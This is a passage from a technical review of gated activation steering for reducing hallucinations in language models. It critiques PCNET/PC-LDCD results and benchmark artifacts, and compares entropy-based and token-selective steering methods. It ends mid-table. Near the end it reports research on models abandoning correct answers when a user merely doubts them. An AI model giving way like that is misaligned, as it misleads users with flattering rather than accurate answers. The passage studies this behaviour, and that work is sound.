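In the toy example, S is 2.5 at (0, 0) and 9.8 at (4, 0).

S is a learned score and not an exact probability, so "likelihood" is a loose term for it. PCNET multiplies the log density of each leaf by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the result no longer has a total probability of 1. For instance, halving the log density of a standard bell curve leaves an area of about 2.24 under it. Nielsen and colleagues call the circuit's output unnormalised. This does little harm in a trained circuit, because the missing constant shifts every score equally and the threshold accounts for the shift.

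They train the circuit and the compressing network together on 250 correct and 250 hallucinated examples, where "hallucinated" means factually wrong. The language model itself stays fixed. With S⁺ for the score of a correct example and S⁻ for that of a wrong one, training minimises the average of

αS⁺ + (1 − α) max(0, γ + S⁺ − S⁻)

with α = 0.8 and γ = 5. The first term makes correct answers look ordinary. The second adds a penalty unless the wrong answer scores at least 5 points higher than the correct one. If S⁺ = 1 and S⁻ = 4, the gap is 2 points too small, and the loss is 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Once S⁻ reaches 6, the penalty disappears.

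PCNET is therefore less of an anomaly detector than its description suggests. It learns from labelled mistakes, and the compressing network can keep whichever features separate them from correct answers. PCNET then detects unusual activations in a space trained to make that separation, so it has much in common with the probes of MERA and FASB.

### One token through the gate

The threshold τ is the score that gives the highest F1 on validation data. At each token, PCNET computes S for the current activation, and a sigmoid turns it into a strength between 0 and 1:

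β = σ(S − τ)

If β is below 0.05, the model picks its next token as usual. Otherwise, PC-LDCD takes the eight most probable tokens, estimates the activation that each would lead to, and chooses the token c with the highest

log P(c) − β × S(c)

where P(c) is the model's probability for c and S(c) is PCNET's score for the activation that would follow.

Nielsen and colleagues give the example of a question about what to take for a viral infection. Qwen3-4B recommended antibiotics, and with PC-LDCD it recommended rest and fluids. To see how the arithmetic could produce such a change, suppose that τ = 3 and the current activation has S = 4, so β = σ(1) = 0.731. Two of the eight candidates, with invented numbers, are:

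| Candidate | P(c) | log P(c) | S(c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotics | 0.6 | −0.51 | 5 | −4.17 |
| rest | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2 | −3.07 |

The model would have written "antibiotics", but "rest" has the higher total. If the current activation had S = 0, β would be 0.047, and PC-LDCD would keep "antibiotics".

The gate starts to act well below its threshold. β reaches 0.05 when S is 2.94 points below τ, and at τ the correction already has half its maximum strength. In the example, "rest" overtakes "antibiotics" once S exceeds about 2.45. A threshold chosen by F1 also allows many false alarms, since F1 does not count answers correctly left alone.

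Re-ranking has two advantages over adding a vector. Later layers never receive an artificially shifted activation, and every candidate is a token to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability, which helps keep the text fluent. But PCNET must now both assess the current activation correctly and compare the possible next ones correctly. If it wrongly rates the activation that would follow a correct word as more unusual than the one that would follow a false word, re-ranking replaces the correct word with the false one. The study of minus signs by Agarwal and colleagues showed that one wrong token can be enough to make an answer wrong.

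The look-ahead is also approximate. Computing the next activation exactly would require running each candidate through every layer, but Nielsen and colleagues count only a pass through the final layer for each candidate.

Choosing among tokens does not make a correction selective either. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examined methods that adjust token scores when a model answers whether an object appears in an image. For one of them, the size of the adjustment separated false "yes" answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.523, about chance. Applying the same constant adjustment to every question raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods. Any protection for correct answers must therefore come from PCNET's scores.

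### Near-perfect detection of implausible answers

Nielsen and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, CoQA and SQuAD v2.0. CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, and SQuAD v2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer. Across the four models, PCNET's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.98 on CoQA, 0.97 to 0.98 on SQuAD, 0.91 to 0.98 on TriviaQA and 0.66 to 0.81 on TruthfulQA.

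The first three ranges are remarkably high for a detector of factual errors. Liu's medical probe reached only 0.610. The published examples suggest that the hallucinated answers were easy to detect because they look like correct answers to other questions. The hallucinated answer to "Who was Henry VIII's second wife?" is "PARIS", the one for Sheffield United's nickname is "Hugh Quarshie", and the one for the county whose highest point is Brown Willy is "ROBERT SCHUMANN". A language model that doesn't know Henry's second wife is far more likely to name the wrong woman than a city.

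The results for AutoFact, one of the rival detectors, also suggest that every model received the same stored answers. AutoFact judges an answer from its text, and its AUROC was practically identical for all four models: 0.56 on CoQA, 0.58 on SQuAD, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.34 or 0.35 on TruthfulQA. These figures should have varied if each model had written its own answers.

Detecting a mismatched answer is much easier than detecting a plausible mistake. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) audited 22 detectors and found that high scores often came from how a benchmark supplied its answers. On one benchmark, their own probe had an AUROC of 0.96 with supplied answers and 0.62 when the model answered freely. They warn that a gate trained on supplied answers can even give the opposite of the intended signal when deployed. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) likewise argue that detection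 scores are hard to compare between benchmarks that obtain their outputs differently.

Both studies also tested HaloScope, another rival detector. Nielsen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 for it on Llama-3.1-8B outside TruthfulQA, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu, using a different Llama model, found it near chance on five of six benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the only benchmark the studies share, both found it weak, with scores of 0.53 to 0.61 in Nielsen and colleagues' tests and 0.51 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's. This is consistent with Nielsen and colleagues' other three benchmarks being unusually easy, though the models and implementations also differed.

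PCNET's lead over the other detectors may come from its training data rather than its circuit. PCNET learns from answers labelled right or wrong, whereas HaloScope uses unlabelled text and the other detectors do not learn from such labels either. A plain linear probe trained on the same 500 labelled examples would have been the natural comparison. On CoQA, PCNET came close to its best performance with only 100 training examples, which again suggests that the task is easy.

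TruthfulQA is the more informative benchmark here because its false answers are popular misconceptions that a model might well produce. They also challenge the premise that errors look unusual, since a misconception that occurs often in the training data may produce an ordinary activation. *HACK* (2025) found a related pattern in models' certainty. Between 9% and 43% of the false answers that models gave despite knowing the right one had high certainty, and many correct answers had low certainty. Certainty is not the same as PCNET's density, but a gate that relied on either would miss some high-certainty errors and alter some low-certainty correct answers.

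### Repairs and breakages with and without the gate

To test correction, Nielsen and colleagues used 150 correct and 150 hallucinated samples per run and repeated each run with three random seeds. Baseline accuracy is therefore 50% by construction. They compared PC-LDCD with five other methods, each with and without PCNET as a gate:

- ITI adds its fixed vectors to attention heads.
- SADI, from *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (2024), finds the activation entries that differ most between good and bad examples, then scales those entries of the current input.
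- AdaSteer also edits activations with a strength that depends on the input. It is an odd choice here, because *AdaSteer* (2025) presents it as a defence against jailbreaks, not factual errors.
- DoLa changes token scores by contrasting the predictions of late and early layers.
- ICD contrasts the model's token scores with those of a version deliberately made to hallucinate.

The next table gives their averages. "Preservation" is the percentage of correct answers that the gate protected. The last two columns average the published scores on SQuAD, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA.

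| Method | Break rate, no gate | Preservation, with gate | Mean score, no gate | Mean score, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 63.5% | 76.9% | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| SADI | 53.7% | 78.6% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| AdaSteer | 55.8% | 78.1% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| DoLa | 55.3% | 77.8% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| ICD | 57.0% | 77.2% | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| PC-LDCD | 53.7% | 79.3% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Gating raised every method's average score on all three benchmarks. This is the study's best evidence for correcting selectively, but the 50% baseline and the odd wrong answers limit how far it applies to ordinary use.

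By the definition in the table where it appears, the 53.7% corruption rate is the share of correct answers that PC-LDCD made wrong when applied without a gate. SADI has the same rate. The abstract and conclusion, however, present 53.7% as the rate achieved with PCNET's gate.

These break rates also do not support the asymmetry. Without a gate, the three methods that act on tokens broke 53.7% to 57.0% of correct answers, and the three that edit activations broke 53.7% to 63.5%. Apart from ITI, the two groups do not visibly differ.

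ITI's collapse is probably due more to this particular set-up than to ITI itself. Without the gate, ITI averaged 0.18 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.50 with no intervention. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports that ITI raised the combined truthfulness score from 36.9% to 47.3% for Mistral-7B and from 43.0% to 53.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. A steering strength too high for the models in this set-up, or a fault in the implementation, could explain the difference.

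Preservation differs by only 2.4 points between the best and worst methods, while each figure has a standard deviation of about 24 points. Much of that spread presumably comes from differences between models, which affect all the methods alike. A paired comparison might therefore find a small but consistent advantage, but Nielsen and colleagues do not report one. Since all six methods use the same gate, there is little reason to expect a large difference.

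PC-LDCD had the highest share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA for Qwen (0.78) and Mistral (0.72), and it tied with ICD for Llama-3.1-8B (0.69). For Llama-3.2-1B, it stayed at 0.50. It also shifted probability from the benchmark's false answer options to its true ones, raising the share on true options from 0.50 to 0.72 for Mistral. However, separating supplied true statements from false ones is close to what PCNET is trained to do.

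### What counted as a repair

The stored answers also cast doubt on the repairs. If the model did not write the "original" answer, then any intervention that makes the model generate its own will replace "PARIS" with that new answer, which may well be "Anne Boleyn". This would count as a repair even if the correction did nothing.

AdaSteer's results fit this explanation. With the gate, it left all three TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores unchanged to two decimal places in every model, so its edit seems to have done almost nothing there. Yet it raised Mistral's TriviaQA score from 0.50 to 0.84. The simpler reading is that most of this gain came from Mistral answering the question itself, though the edit may instead have been inactive during multiple-choice scoring.

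PC-LDCD's average TriviaQA score for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral was about 0.71 in the main test but only 0.29 in a separate comparison with retrieval, which adds relevant passages to the prompt. The retrieval test may differ in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain if both tests measure the same thing.

Stored answers would also distort the break rate. When the stored answer is correct and the model's own answer is wrong, the result counts as a breakage, even if the model never had the right answer. The 53.7% would then partly measure how often these models fail such questions unaided.

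The scoring also introduces errors. Nielsen and colleagues print three examples of answers that a correction "corrupted", but two of them are still right. Asked what Botswana was called until 1966, the model replaced "Bechuanaland" with a paragraph that begins with the same name. It also replaced "CASTLE BAR" with a sentence naming Castlebar as the county town of Mayo. Only the third correction broke a right answer, by attributing Kent's flag to Hampshire. The scoring also counts an answer that correctly places Brown Willy in Cornwall as a failed repair, perhaps because false details follow. A few examples cannot show how common such errors are, but they suggest that the published break rates are too high.

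### The no-regret result and false alarms

Nielsen and colleagues prove what they call a no-regret property. For any small number δ, if

S ≤ τ − log(1/δ − 1)

then β is at most δ, and the correction changes each candidate's log probability by no more than δ times the largest absolute value of S(c) among the candidates. With δ = 0.05, the condition is that S lies at least 2.94 points below τ. PC-LDCD switches itself off there, so the model picks exactly the token it would have picked anyway.

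This is true, but it covers only activations that PCNET has already accepted as factual. It doesn't establish how many correct answers PCNET accepts. Over-correction happens on correct answers with a high S, which the proof doesn't cover. As with MERA, a long answer passes through the gate many times, and each pass can raise a false alarm.

The gate fires often, at rates of 77.9% for Llama-3.2-1B, 58.3% for Mistral, 45.4% for Qwen and 41.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Nielsen and colleagues define this rate in one place as a share of prompts and in another as a share of decoding steps. If it is a share of prompts in the balanced test, a perfect gate would fire on exactly half of them, so Llama-3.2-1B's gate must have fired on at least 56% of correct answers and Mistral's on at least 17%. On the same assumption, the gates for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B must have missed at least 9% and 17% of wrong answers,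 respectively, but their rates don't imply any false alarms.

A gate that fired at random could also fire at different rates in different models, so they are wrong to take the variation between models as confirmation that PCNET intervenes selectively. Separate firing rates for correct and wrong answers would be useful, but they do not report them.

False alarms are likely to increase on unfamiliar questions, because a correct answer on a new subject may also look unlike the correct answers in the training set. Nielsen and colleagues don't report training PCNET on one benchmark and applying it to another. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried this with their own probe, its AUROC fell from 0.804 on its training benchmark to between 0.48 and 0.60 on the five others.

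The opposite rule of leaving unusual inputs alone looks safer on such questions. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* also tests a simple gate that weakens steering for prompts further from the examples of unwanted behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gate kept the accuracy of four steering methods on general knowledge and maths close to the unsteered level, but lowered their TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

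### The same results at a realistic baseline

A test set where half the original outputs are wrong makes any correction look better than it would in most applications, which have far fewer errors to repair. The accuracy formula gives an estimate of what the published rates would mean at other baselines. The estimates below are illustrations based on averaged figures, not predictions for any one model.

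With the gate, PC-LDCD scored 0.87 on SQuAD, 0.67 on TruthfulQA and 0.72 on TriviaQA, a mean of 0.753. Suppose first that a preservation rate of 79.3% means that 79.3% of all correct answers stayed correct. The break rate B is then 20.7%. At a baseline of 0.5, the fix rate F has to satisfy

0.5 × 0.793 + 0.5 × F = 0.753

which gives F = 0.714. Gains and losses balance when (1 − a)F = aB, or

a = F/(F + B) = 0.714/(0.714 + 0.207) = 0.775

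On this reading, gated correction raises accuracy only if the model is right less than about 78% of the time.

Under the definition, preservation could also mean the share of otherwise broken answers that the gate saved. Without the gate, PC-LDCD broke 53.7% of correct answers. If the gate saved 79.3% of those, the remaining break rate is 0.537 × 0.207 = 0.111. The same equation then gives F = 0.618, and the limit becomes 0.618/(0.618 + 0.111), or about 85%.

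The ungated version's mean score of 0.637 and break rate of 53.7% imply a fix rate of 81% and a limit of only 60%. The gate prevents some repairs but many more breakages. The table shows the resulting accuracy at four baselines.

| Baseline accuracy | No gate | Gate, 79.3% of correct answers kept | Gate, 79.3% of breakages prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.7% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 56.7% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
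| 80% | 53.2% | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| 90% | 49.8% | 78.5% | 86.2% |

A model that is right 90% of the time would lose about 4 points of accuracy on the more favourable reading and more than 11 on the other.

Any weakness in the test also affects these limits. If real mistakes are only half as easy to repair as the borrowed answers, the first limit falls from 78% to 63%. If half of the counted breakages are really correct answers in different words, the first limit rises to 87%. The averages may also cover different benchmarks. If ITI's three scores without the gate are shares of right answers, they imply that it broke at least 78% of correct answers on those benchmarks, but its reported break rate is 63.5%. The break rates probably also include CoQA.

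TruthfulQA is one benchmark where unsteered scores are low enough for gated correction to help. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Mistral-7B scored 36.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 43.0% without steering, well below either limit. TruthfulQA is also the benchmark on which PCNET was worst at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

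## Choosing which tokens to steer

PCNET, the gate that Nielsen and colleagues built, checks every token for signs of a false answer. Other methods assume that some tokens need the edit more than others, and choose which to steer by how uncertain the model is, how much it relies on an image, or how far its activation lies from the desired behaviour. Steering fewer tokens usually keeps the text more fluent, but it protects a correct answer only if the gate skips the tokens that determine that answer.

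### Steering where the model is uncertain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives each possible next token a probability p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

summed over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there were only three tokens. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. With 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1.09, just below the maximum of log 3 = 1.10. Dividing by that maximum gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, here 0.10 and 0.99.

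Selecting tokens by high entropy picks the ones that are easiest to change, whether or not they are wrong. As with the minus signs, a token with a narrow lead over the alternatives is easier to change, even if it is correct. High entropy may also just mean that the text could continue in several good ways, such as with "big" or "large".

### A cap on strength for confident tokens

*Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering (TLVS), a method for models that describe images and sometimes name objects that aren't there. TLVS steers the model to rely more on the image, and uses entropy to limit the steering.

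The main gate measures how much the next token depends on the image. TLVS runs the model with the image and without it, then compares the two sets of next-token probabilities, p and q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q). For most tokens the two are almost the same, because the preceding words largely determine what comes next. TLVS expresses the divergence as z, the number of standard deviations above its average, and sets the steering strength to

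λ = 1.5 × σ(z − 2.25)

where σ is the sigmoid function. An average token, with z = 0, gets a strength of 0.14. A token with z = 3 gets 1.02.

A second sigmoid turns the entropy into a cap on λ. If the model is confident and the cap is 0.3, the token with z = 3 gets λ = 0.3 instead of 1.02. But the default settings measure confidence with a margin instead of entropy, and Zhang and colleagues did not test TLVS without the cap, so their results can't show whether an entropy cap helps.

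They do show the overall effect of varying the strength. AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, measures how many responses contain invented content and what share of the real objects they name. The second figure matters for over-correction because a model can avoid inventing objects by naming fewer objects overall. Each cell gives responses with invented content, then real objects named.

| Steering | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
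|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% / 50.3% | 29.0% / 51.6% |
| Same strength at every token | 28.1% / 44.5% | 20.0% / 48.9% |
| TLVS | 19.7% / 51.8% | 16.7% / 51.2% |

Constant steering made LLaVA name about 12% fewer real objects. TLVS reversed that loss and made the model invent even fewer objects. Merely steering less on average might have recovered the real objects, but it would probably have left more invented ones.

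The benefit was less complete when Qwen captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. TLVS halved the share of captions with an invented object, from 24.0% to 12.0%, but the share of real objects named fell from 86.7% to 83.9%.

On average, TLVS steered words for invented objects most strongly, but it also steered words for real objects more strongly than other words. This may do little harm because the edit pushes the output toward the image, which supports a correct object word. An edit without that property would be riskier at the same tokens. TLVS also roughly doubles generation time, from 31 to 64 milliseconds per token, because it runs the model twice.

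### A lower threshold for uncertain tokens

Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, use entropy to help decide whether to steer at all. Their method, EGDR, also adds a vector v that points toward relying on the image. It computes a risk score for each activation h:

R = −cos(h, v)

The risk R is high when the activation points away from v. A fixed gate steers whenever R exceeds a threshold τ. Alvi and colleagues set τ at the 80th percentile of the scores for correct calibration answers, so the gate steers about 20% of those answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, τ is −0.094.

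EGDR lowers the threshold when the model is uncertain:

effective threshold = τ − 0.5 × ê × |τ|

Here ê is the normalised entropy, rescaled so that 0.008 becomes 0 and 0.059 becomes 1. Values below that range become 0 and values above it become 1. At ê = 0 the threshold stays at −0.094, and at ê = 1 it falls to −0.141. An activation with a risk of −0.12 is therefore steered only if the model is uncertain. The formula uses |τ| because τ is negative. Multiplying τ by (1 − 0.5ê) would raise the threshold to −0.047 at ê = 1 and make uncertain tokens less likely to be steered.

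The very narrow range for ê comes from tokens at which the model commits to a short answer. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, an even choice between two tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.067, which is enough to set ê to 1. In long captions, 71.6% of tokens exceeded the upper end of the range, so EGDR mostly switches between two thresholds.

EGDR also uses the entropy of the previous prediction, because the entropy for the next token can be computed only after the last layer, too late to decide on an edit at an earlier one. This entropy measures how uncertain the model was when it chose the token it has just written. The first token has no previous prediction, so EGDR treats it as the fixed gate does.

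Alvi and colleagues lowered the fixed threshold until its gate triggered edits as often as EGDR did, to separate the effect of the edits' timing from the effect of their number. The table gives the results for captions of COCO photographs, averaged over ten samples of 500 images.

| Gate | Tokens steered | Captions with an invented object | Object mentions that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
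| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| EGDR | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |

EGDR reduced the share of captions with an invented object by 24 percentage points. The fixed gate accounts for 21 of those points. Steering more tokens adds 1.5, and choosing them by entropy adds another 1.5. Alvi and colleagues call the gain from entropy modest and give no confidence intervals. A milder version of EGDR, which steered only 38.1% of tokens, did about as well as the lower fixed threshold (30.5% and 13.9%). Choosing tokens by entropy may therefore give the same benefit with fewer edits.

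EGDR's advantage over the original fixed gate grew with the length limit, from 0.5 points at 64 tokens to 3 points at 512. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the fixed gate lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 30.0% to 26.0%, and EGDR lowered it to 24.5%. But this test had no control that fired as often as EGDR.

These measures count invented objects but not real ones dropped from captions. EGDR shortened captions from an average of 96.1 words to 87.6. In a published example, the unsteered model's caption for a street scene mentioned an invented frisbee and a bus. The automatic check did not flag the bus as invented. Both steered captions left out the frisbee and the bus.

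Results on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, are clearer evidence of breakage. On the hardest set of questions, EGDR barely changed overall accuracy, from 83.25% to 83.50%. Accuracy on objects that were present rose from 78.7% to 83.2%. Since half of the answers should be "yes", accuracy on absent objects must have fallen from 87.8% to 83.8%, so the edit broke at least 4.6% of the correct "no" answers. The fixed gate produced almost the same figures, so the damage comes from the underlying steering and its settings, and using entropy did not prevent it.

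### When the model is sure and wrong

The main objection to entropy gates is that models are often confident when they are wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after instruction tuning on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each model gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers before tuning and between 560 and 2,061 after. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that had drawn a confident wrong answer, 68.4% of the errors kept recurring.

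A gate that steers only answers below 0.95 would miss all of these errors. But in the tuned models they make up only 5% to 16% of wrong answers, so the gate would still catch at least 84%.

False alarms on correct answers would be a larger problem. By the same counts, between 30% and 55% of the tuned models' correct answers have confidence below 0.95. Suppose a gate fires on 90% of wrong answers and half of right ones, and the edit repairs 30% of the wrong answers it changes and breaks 10% of the right ones. Accuracy then rises by 1.4 points from a baseline of 80% but falls by 3.4 points from a baseline of 95%. A token-level gate could do better or worse, since the counts are based on confidence in whole answers.

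Changing the threshold would not solve this, because entropy only weakly separates confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. Probes on the middle and late layers of related Mistral models reached 0.75 to 0.82, so activations may contain a somewhat better signal than the final probabilities.

Huang and colleagues also tested five ways of removing confident errors without retraining the model, and required each to keep at least 97% of confident correct answers. On Llama-3-8B, only three met the requirement:

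- Withholding answers with high entropy removed 4.8% of the confident errors.
- Sampling ten answers and checking whether they agree removed 6.8%.
- Contrasting layers with DoLa removed 8.3%.

A warning in the prompt removed 5.6% of the errors but kept only 65.2% of the correct answers. Asking the model to review its answer removed 4.9% of the errors and kept 81.4% of the correct answers. The removal figures are generous because they include errors that the model replaced with a refusal to answer.

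None of the five methods edits activations, so steering might do better than they did. Still, the figures show that losing 3% of correct answers can outweigh the errors removed. The test used equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers, but on the full set of questions Llama-3-8B gave 10,210 confident right answers and 637 confident wrong ones. At the same rates, DoLa would remove about 53 errors and lose about 296 correct answers.

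### How far random selection goes

We need to know how well steering random tokens works before we can credit a gate with choosing the right ones. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested this with Stochastic Token Steering, which steers each token with a fixed probability p. They used it to reduce toxicity and make text sound fearful or sad.

On Llama-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering them all. For emotions, steering about 70% of the tokens gave over 75% of the full effect. A gate that keeps most of the effect while steering half as many tokens is therefore not necessarily selecting the important ones. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered.

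Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best steering strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls. Users who steer fewer tokens will probably steer each one more strongly, which undoes part of the benefit of steering fewer.

Selecting tokens at random gives correct answers little protection. If a correct answer depends on one token, steering a random half of the tokens leaves that token unchanged half of the time. If the answer depends on five tokens, the chance that none of them is steered is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

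### Steering the tokens furthest from the target

*Right Token, Right Time* tests whether an informed choice of tokens works better than a random one. It limits all methods to steering the same share of tokens, so they differ only in which tokens they pick. As in the random tests, the targets are toxicity, fear and sadness. The direction v comes from the ten features of a sparse autoencoder that best distinguish text with the target attribute, such as toxic text, from neutral text.

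The simpler of its two new gates, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how well each activation already matches the desired behaviour:

s = h·u

where u is v, reversed if the aim is to suppress the behaviour. CFP steers the token if s is at or below a threshold, chosen on held-out text so that the gate uses up its budget. If five tokens have alignments of 3, −1, 2, 0 and −2 and the threshold is −1, CFP steers the second and the fifth.

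CFP considers each token separately, so it treats a brief dip in the same way as a long drift away from the target. The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. It first standardises the alignment, so that ŝ = 0 is typical and ŝ = 1 is one standard deviation better. With the published settings, it then computes, for each token:

- the shortfall from a target level of 0.75, e = 0.75 − ŝ
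- a running average of recent shortfalls, ē = 0.8 × (previous ē) + 0.2 × e
- the chance of steering, p₀ + e + 0.2ē, limited to the range from 0 to 1

CLABS then steers the token with that probability. The constant p₀ sets the budget. The trace below uses p₀ = −0.4, an illustrative value that gives a typical token a 50% chance of being steered once the average has settled. The trace leaves out any effect of steering on later alignments.

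| Token | Alignment ŝ | Shortfall e | Running average ē | Chance of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 66% |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 68% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 21% |

Tokens 2 to 4 are equally far from the target, but the chance of steering rises as the drift continues. Token 5 is as well aligned as token 1 but more likely to be steered, because it follows the drift. The effect is modest, since the running average has only a fifth the weight of the current shortfall.

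Such a rule could overshoot and swing back and forth, because each edit changes the alignments that determine later edits. *Right Token, Right Time* proves that this does not happen in a simplified model, where a fraction φ of one token's alignment carries over to the next and each edit adds g. With the published settings, g ≤ φ is sufficient if the chance of steering stays strictly between 0 and 1. The proof covers only this linear approximation. It also concerns the alignment score rather than factual accuracy, so a stable gate could still allow an edit that changes a correct fact.

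### What an informed choice gains

Every gate in the experiments used the same direction, layer, strength and decoding settings. The researchers calibrated each gate, with steering switched on, to steer the same share of tokens, and its share on new prompts stayed within 4 percentage points of that target. The controls included random selection and two entropy gates, one that steers after a high-entropy prediction and one that steers after a sharp rise in entropy. Both entropy gates come from a method that normally also uses a trained value model and a search over several outputs, so the comparison tests only the method's selection signal.

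When steering the fewest tokens, CFP and CLABS changed the text's toxicity or emotion two to three times as much as the random and entropy gates did. The differences shrank as the gates steered more tokens, because their choices increasingly overlapped. By steering about half of the tokens, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect on emotion that steering every token had. Uncertainty was a poor guide to which tokens to steer for toxicity and emotion, presumably because a model can assign a high probability to a toxic word.

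The researchers applied the toxicity edit to Gemma-2-2B on 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, to see how steering affected ordinary replies. Two language models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the steered or the unsteered reply was better. A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred steering.

| Gate | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5-mini | Win rate, Sonnet 4.6 |
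|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 23.0 | – | – |
| Every token | 100% | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Random | 50% | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| High entropy | 50% | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Rise in entropy | 50% | 29.4 | 50.8% | 55.0% |
| CFP | 50% | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| CLABS | 50% | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

CLABS kept perplexity close to the unsteered level, while steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens raised it by 7 points. The choice of tokens therefore affects fluency as well as the size of the effect. The win rates vary by 2 to 3 points between runs, so they don't show a difference between CFP and CLABS, and they are only weak evidence that either differs from the high-entropy gate.

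The running average in CLABS adds a little to its effect. In a separate test with shorter replies, again with half of the tokens steered, CLABS lowered the toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.21 without the running average, 0.15 with only the running average, and 0.12 when every token had the same chance of being steered. Each figure varies by 0.02 or 0.03 between runs.

Results were worse when the edit conflicted with the task. With half of Gemma's tokens steered toward fear, CLABS had a perplexity of 25.4, but its win rates were only 44.6% and 46.2%. For sadness on Llama-3.1-8B, its win rates were 47.1% and 47.6%. Steering every token gave lower win rates in both cases, between 38% and 41%.

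### Fluent replies can still be wrong

The study steered toxicity and emotion, so it shows that choosing tokens well can preserve fluency and helpfulness, but not that correct answers stay correct. The judges' instructions list correctness as only one part of overall quality, and the judges had no reference answers. Wins can also offset losses in a win rate. With CLABS at half of the tokens, GPT-5-mini could have judged up to 43.8% of the toxicity-steered replies worse than the originals.

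In one published example, steering changed a model's factual claims without making the text less fluent. Given the start of a sentence about basketball, the unsteered model wrote that the 2018–19 season was under way and the Boston Celtics had started well. When CFP steered it toward sadness, it wrote that the season was over for the University at Albany. The prompt has no single correct continuation, so the steered text isn't an error, but the same kind of change would make a correct answer to a question about the season wrong.

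Applying these gates to factual errors would require a direction that separates true from false answers, and Liu's medical tests suggest that such a direction may overlap with what correct answers depend on. The budget would also have to suit the error rate. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, its answers are equally long, and the gate steers half of all tokens. Even if the gate steers every token in the wrong answers, it must also steer 47% of the tokens in the correct ones to reach half. With a budget of 5%, a perfect gate could steer only the wrong answers.

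## When selective steering still fails, and how to test a claimed repair

Selective steering can fall short because the gate chooses the wrong answers to steer, or because the edit repairs so few errors that even a perfect gate would gain little. The total change in accuracy doesn't show which. To find out, it helps to compare the method with an oracle gate that steers only wrong answers, a gate that fires at random, and an edit in a random direction.

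### Making a model stand its ground

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) studied what models do when a user doubts their answer without giving a reason. The model answers a four-option question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model answers again. It may abandon a right answer, which Lee calls caving, or correct a wrong one. Lee wanted to know whether steering could reduce caving without also reducing correction.

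The steering vector was the difference in mean activations, just after the user's challenge, between cases where the model kept a right answer and cases where it abandoned one. Adding this vector at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B cut the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to 0%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change because the two effects nearly cancelled. At the baseline accuracy of about 66%, keeping every right answer adds 0.66 × 6.1 = 4.0 percentage points, while the lost corrections subtract 0.34 × 12.3 = 4.2 points.

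The vector had only made the model less likely to change its answers in general. Lee tried to make the vector more selective by removing the part it shared with the matching vector for wrong answers, but the trade-off stayed the same. If the evaluation had counted only caving, this edit would have looked like a complete success.

### Is the gate or the edit to blame?

Lee tried to remedy this with a gate, applying the "keep your answer" vector only where the gate predicted that the first answer was right. Some versions also applied the opposite vector elsewhere. The table shows the largest accuracy gains, in percentage points.

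| Model | Best real gate | Oracle gate |
|---|---|---|
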